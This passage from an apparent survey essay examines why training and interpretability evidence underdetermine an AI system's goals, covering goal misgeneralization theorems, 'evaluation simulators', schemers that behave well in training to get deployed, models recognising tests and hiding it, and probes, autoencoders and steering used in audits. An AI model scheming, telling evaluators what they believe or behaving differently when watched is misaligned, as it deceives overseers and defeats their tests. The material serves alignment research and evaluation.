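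Suppose training may produce any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. Suppose also that training is ambiguous between U and another objective, Ũ, whose best policies do very badly by the standard of U somewhere outside S. Then training may produce an agent that shows goal misgeneralization.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may produce it. But in some situation outside S, it does very badly by the standard of U.

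Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training does not distinguish between agents that are optimal throughout S, it may output an "evaluation simulator" instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training, and its conclusion is stronger. If the mistakes are learnable, meaning that an agent can predict them from what it observes, then every agent that is optimal for the training objective is an evaluation simulator. Suppose 100 of the training programs contain a certain kind of bug and the engineer misses it in 90 of them. A system that labels all 100 as correct agrees with the engineer 90 times, while an honest one agrees only 10 times. If the engineer missed the bug in only 10 programs,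 and the system could not predict which, honesty would be the better strategy.

Developers who worry about subtle bugs might add subtle code to the training data and ask the same engineer to label it, but the engineer's mistakes would then favour the wrong goal over the right one. Developers need labels that are correct where the engineer is wrong, perhaps from programs with deliberately planted bugs. Better instruments would also let them check more answers, though probably never all of them.

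Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it shows only that training may produce the wrong agent and gives no estimate of how likely this is. It also assumes indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, training may output either agent. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that the developers cannot be certain of getting an honest one. The theorem also shows that perfect feedback during training is not enough to remove the doubt. An inductive bias towards honesty could remove it, but the developers would need some other way of knowing that their method had this bias. Theorem 5.1 does not require indifference, but it does require a fully optimal agent, and real training may stop well short of that.

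Inductive bias could also favour the wrong agent. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, worry that training will prefer simple goals to intended ones that reflect complicated human values. They draw on Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, in which every possible setting of a network's parameters has a probability that changes with the data. After n examples, the logarithm of a solution's probability is roughly

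−(n·L + λ·log n),

plus a constant that is the same for all solutions. L is the solution's average error on the examples and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an average error 0.01 higher than the intended one, but its λ is lower by 5. It remains the more probable of the two until n passes 4,000 or so. If the two fit equally well, the errors cancel and the simple solution leads by 5·log n, which goes on growing. More data of the same kind would then strengthen the preference for the simple solution. Neural networks do not learn by exact Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a rough guide to what training does. It is also unclear whether honesty or imitation of the engineer is simpler.

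### How far past behaviour constrains future behaviour

Developers could manage without knowing a system's goal if its past behaviour were enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the system takes the action it expects to have the best results and has learned correctly what each action leads to in its training environment.

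In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible recover. Its training data show how often patients recover under each treatment, and with what blood pressure. Its developers then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data but make different predictions for the new patients. In the first model, 80 per cent would recover with B and 20 per cent with A. In the second, 80 per cent would recover with A and 40 per cent with B. The system's past behaviour does not show which model it relies on, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose, even though its goal is known and unchanged.

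Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Let Δ be the recovery rate the system expects from B minus the rate it expects from A. Δ could be anything from −1 to 1, but the training data confine it to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either action. In other cases the whole range lies on one side of zero, and the observer can rule one out. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further.

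All this depends on knowing the goal. If the system has learned its own notion of recovery, which applies to at least 90 per cent of the patients who have recovered by the official measure, the range for Δ widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the learned goal relates to the official one, the range is −1 to 1 again, whatever the system has done in the past. This matches Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people.

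### Motives that fit the same training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, applies the problem to the motives of advanced AI systems. In this model, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal tendencies lead to rewarded behaviour, and very different motives can produce that behaviour equally well. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer has a long-term goal, such as making many paperclips, and performs well in training because it needs its developers to deploy it. Another system might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests when it writes code, that together produce the rewarded behaviour. The essay predicts that a schemer would try to gain power once deployed, whereas a reward-seeker would be easier to control. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes that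 the model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

Experiments can separate some of these motives. Developers could credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept. A system that wanted influence after deployment would refuse in order to hide that goal, but a system with good motives would refuse too, so the experiment would not distinguish between those two.

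The CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not anyone was testing it. But a schemer has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being trained or tested, so further tests help only if it fails to recognise them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

When several motives fit the training data equally well, scheming may seem more likely than wanting reward, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead a system to scheme and only a few amount to wanting reward. The behavioral selection essay includes this argument among several considerations, some of which point the other way. For example, a schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and training may favour systems that skip this step.

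Critics of counting arguments reply that the number of goals that fit the training data is weak evidence about which one a system will learn, because inductive bias may favour the same one every time. CoinRun supports the critics, because agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned to go right. If training picked at random from all the goals that fitted, they should have learned different ones. It would be more relevant to count parameter settings, since training adjusts those. Watanabe's λ is a step in this direction, because a low λ means that a broad range of settings produces the solution, but nobody has measured it for a schemer and an honest system. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor reason to expect scheming, but rejecting the counting argument does not make scheming unlikely.

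### What more data can fix

Training data cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions in every situation it covers, however much of it developers collect. New data can distinguish between them if developers can create a situation where the goals lead to different actions and can give correct feedback there. The system must also behave in that situation as it would in real use. Even then, the training method has to respond to the difference, and in the cheese maze it did so only when the training data varied a good deal.

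Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, expects these problems to shrink as systems become more capable and train on a broader range of situations. He accepts that goals misgeneralize to some degree, but objects that no known case is nearly severe enough to threaten humanity, and that many involve very simple systems. He adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. Thorstad is right that CoinRun is not evidence of catastrophe. But a model's explanation of the mistake is weak evidence about its goals, because a model that had learned to say what its evaluators approve of would give the same explanation.

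Properties of the data other than breadth also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, experimented with different training data for older versions of Claude. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. So developers can influence how a model generalizes without anticipating every situation it will face, but they still need independent evaluations like the audits to find out whether they have succeeded.

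Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out what such evaluations can establish. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a system that has learned from a sample will do on new cases. They represent the developers' intentions by a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test cases, its own way of scoring errors from 0 to 1, and a limit on the average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern stop signs and another rare hazards. Once training is over, the evaluators draw n requirements at random, test the system on k cases for each, and accept it only if it passes every one. If the system exceeds the limit by more than a margin γ on more than a fraction ε of all the requirements, its chance of being accepted is at most

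exp(−n·ε·(1 − exp(−2kγ²))).

With 120 requirements and 35 cases for each, a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5 per cent of the requirements has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

This guarantee holds whatever the system's inductive bias, but it covers only the population of requirements the developers chose. If the engineer's labels define which code is correct, an evaluation simulator could pass every requirement. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases represent the situations the developers care about, which may be false if the system can recognise a test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the question of when a system that learns to satisfy some requirements will also satisfy others it was not trained on.

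## Rival explanations of what happens inside a model

Developers can examine the inside of an AI system as well as its behaviour. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the fixed numbers in these calculations, called weights, and the numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the network's procedure from its weights and activations. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern training that depends on behaviour alone, so they might not apply when developers also use evidence from inside the network.

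The evidence about what happens inside a network is unusually good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any activation to see what happens. But researchers want to explain behaviour in terms of features, the things a network represents, such as a person's name or the edge of an object. No list of a network's parts includes its features, so researchers have to posit them, as physicists posited subatomic particles, and different researchers may posit different ones.

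### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. Between input and output it had two layers of three neurons each. One way to build XOR from simpler operations is

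(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B),

and another is

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

An explanation had to name an algorithm of this sort and say which neurons carry out each step.

Some researchers begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the job alone, and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. In 85 cases it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, with some of its activations counting as 0 and others as 1. Let h be the activations at one stage, N the network's next step, A the algorithm's next step, and τ the translation from activations into 0s and 1s. A reading passed if

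τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)),

so that translating first and then following the algorithm gives the same result as running the network first and then translating.

The same neuron can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if only 2 counts as true, and an OR gate if 1 and 2 both do. Later neurons rule out some interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 each, or more than 45,000 in all.

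Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Their usual test is the interchange intervention. For example, with inputs A = 0, B = 0, the step "A OR B" in the first algorithm above gives 0, and the algorithm outputs 0. If we change the result of that step to 1, its value for A = 0, B = 1, the algorithm outputs 1. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by taking the neurons that supposedly carry out the step and replacing their activations with those from a run on A = 0, B = 1, then checks whether the network's output also changes to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 ways of locating them in it that passed every such test, with at least one for each algorithm.

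Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The conflict is less clear when only the places differ, because a network might contain two working copies of one algorithm. The circuit test also shows only that part of the network could compute XOR by itself, and the complete network may not rely on that part. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore accurately describe spare capacity, but this can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

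The XOR network is a counterexample to the claim that these tests guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't infer from it how many explanations a large language model has. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number fell, but adding operations beyond four didn't reduce it further. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results suggest opposite conclusions about it. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem may disappear in large models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

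### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Large networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Before testing for an algorithm, researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to each of the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this conversion an alignment map. It is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of a successful match does not require that. They proved that without such a restriction the test is empty:

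For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some alignment map makes the two agree under every interchange intervention.

The theorem's main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all possible inputs apart, and that for each possible output some setting of the layer's activations produces it. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly meet both. The first condition allows a sufficiently complicated map to identify the input from the activations and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. The second allows it to set the activations to values that make the network produce the required output. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the planner produced the tea drinker's behaviour whatever her rewards were.

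Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

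Two of Sutter and colleagues' results suggest how to avoid this. A map trained on sentences with some names did badly on sentences with others, so it had probably memorised the names. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The researchers are therefore inclined to trust linear maps, but say they cannot justify this formally. There is also strong evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and the choice of map can change the conclusion. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps suggested that certain variables became hard to find in the third layer, but non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

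### Different features from the same data

Another approach is to find the features automatically. Single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It is trained to represent each set of activations with a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time, and to reconstruct the original activations from them. Researchers treat each unit as a candidate feature, and many hoped these would be the features the model actually uses.

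In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the features of one with those of the other and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

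People could understand some of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well when the feature would be active. The closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. So being able to understand a feature does not show that the model uses it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. Two such lists conflict only if both are taken to be complete. The amount of disagreement also depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

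Some researchers now think autoencoders were a detour. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons are a network's natural parts after all. A project he started in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined. Using better tools, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in a recent language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, although he acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the model's output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. They switched neurons off, among other tests,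 and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. These interventions provide better evidence than a list of inputs that activate a neuron, but they don't show that neurons are the only sensible units.

### Why a truth probe fails

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the input from a model's activations. If a probe could read whether a model takes a sentence to be true, developers might use it to detect lies. Suppose they train one on sentences labelled true or false, and it then fails on new ones. They had assumed that the model has something like beliefs, that the probe had found them, and that the true and false training sentences did not differ in some other way the probe could use. The failure does not show which of these assumptions is false, as Duhem would have predicted.

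Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann described a case of this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed to read truth from activations. Probes trained on ordinary statements did poorly on the same kind of statements with a "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for something in the activations that consistently gives a sentence and its negation opposite answers. They objected that truth is not the only property that fits this description, since whether people commonly believe a sentence might fit just as well. They concluded that these probes had not found beliefs, but left open whether language models have any.

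Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler traced the failure on negated sentences to the training data in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, a sentence's truth shifts the model's activations by roughly

t·g + t·p·h,

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one, and g and h are two perpendicular directions. If all the training sentences are ordinary, p is always 1, and the data cannot separate g from h. A probe that reads along g + h will do perfectly well on them. On negated sentences the part along h changes sign, so the probe's signal shrinks to the difference |g|² − |h|². If h is as long as g, the signal vanishes, and if h is longer, the probe's answers come out backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence isolates g, and a probe built in this way distinguished simple true statements from false ones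 with about 94 per cent accuracy.

This suggests that the fault lay in the original sentences, not in the idea that models represent truth. It does not show that g represents what the model believes. People label the training sentences, so where they are wrong, g may follow their opinion instead of the truth, like the system that learned to predict the engineer's labels. Even if the activations contain the truth, the model may not use it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network. Altering the activations along g and checking whether the model's answers change would be a better test of whether the model uses that information.

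### How researchers choose

One response is to tighten the tests. Researchers could allow only linear maps, or require an explanation to work on names and sentences that weren't used to find it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no difference. This would rule out many circuits that are merely capable of doing the task. Requiring an explanation to work on new cases is easier to defend than allowing only linear maps, because it assumes nothing about how networks store information.

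Another way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to compare their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and breadth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a good explanation compresses what we observe into something shorter that also holds for new cases. They distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as a network from those that match its intermediate steps, and they argue that each network has a single ideal explanation of the second kind. Even if they are right, researchers still have to find it, and they need a map between an algorithm's steps and the network's activations to compare the two. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues reasonably question whether one extra neuron is grounds for rejecting a completely different explanation.

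A third group of researchers asks only that an explanation help them predict and control what a model does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after giving up its more ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks. The paper's example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0 per cent of cases in the existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. The paper reports that the rate rose to about 8 per cent when researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with this recognition. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this. The 8 per cent figure depends on the assumption that subtracting the direction removed the model's awareness of being tested without causing bad behaviour in some other way. Developers can check that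 assumption without a complete account of the network, by subtracting other directions of the same size.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial ones are more urgently needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

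Tools that translate activations into ordinary language have been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so in principle the two copies could use misleading words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also helped automated investigators work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This was a useful test because the researchers knew the answer. Anthropic now uses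 such tools to monitor its models, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
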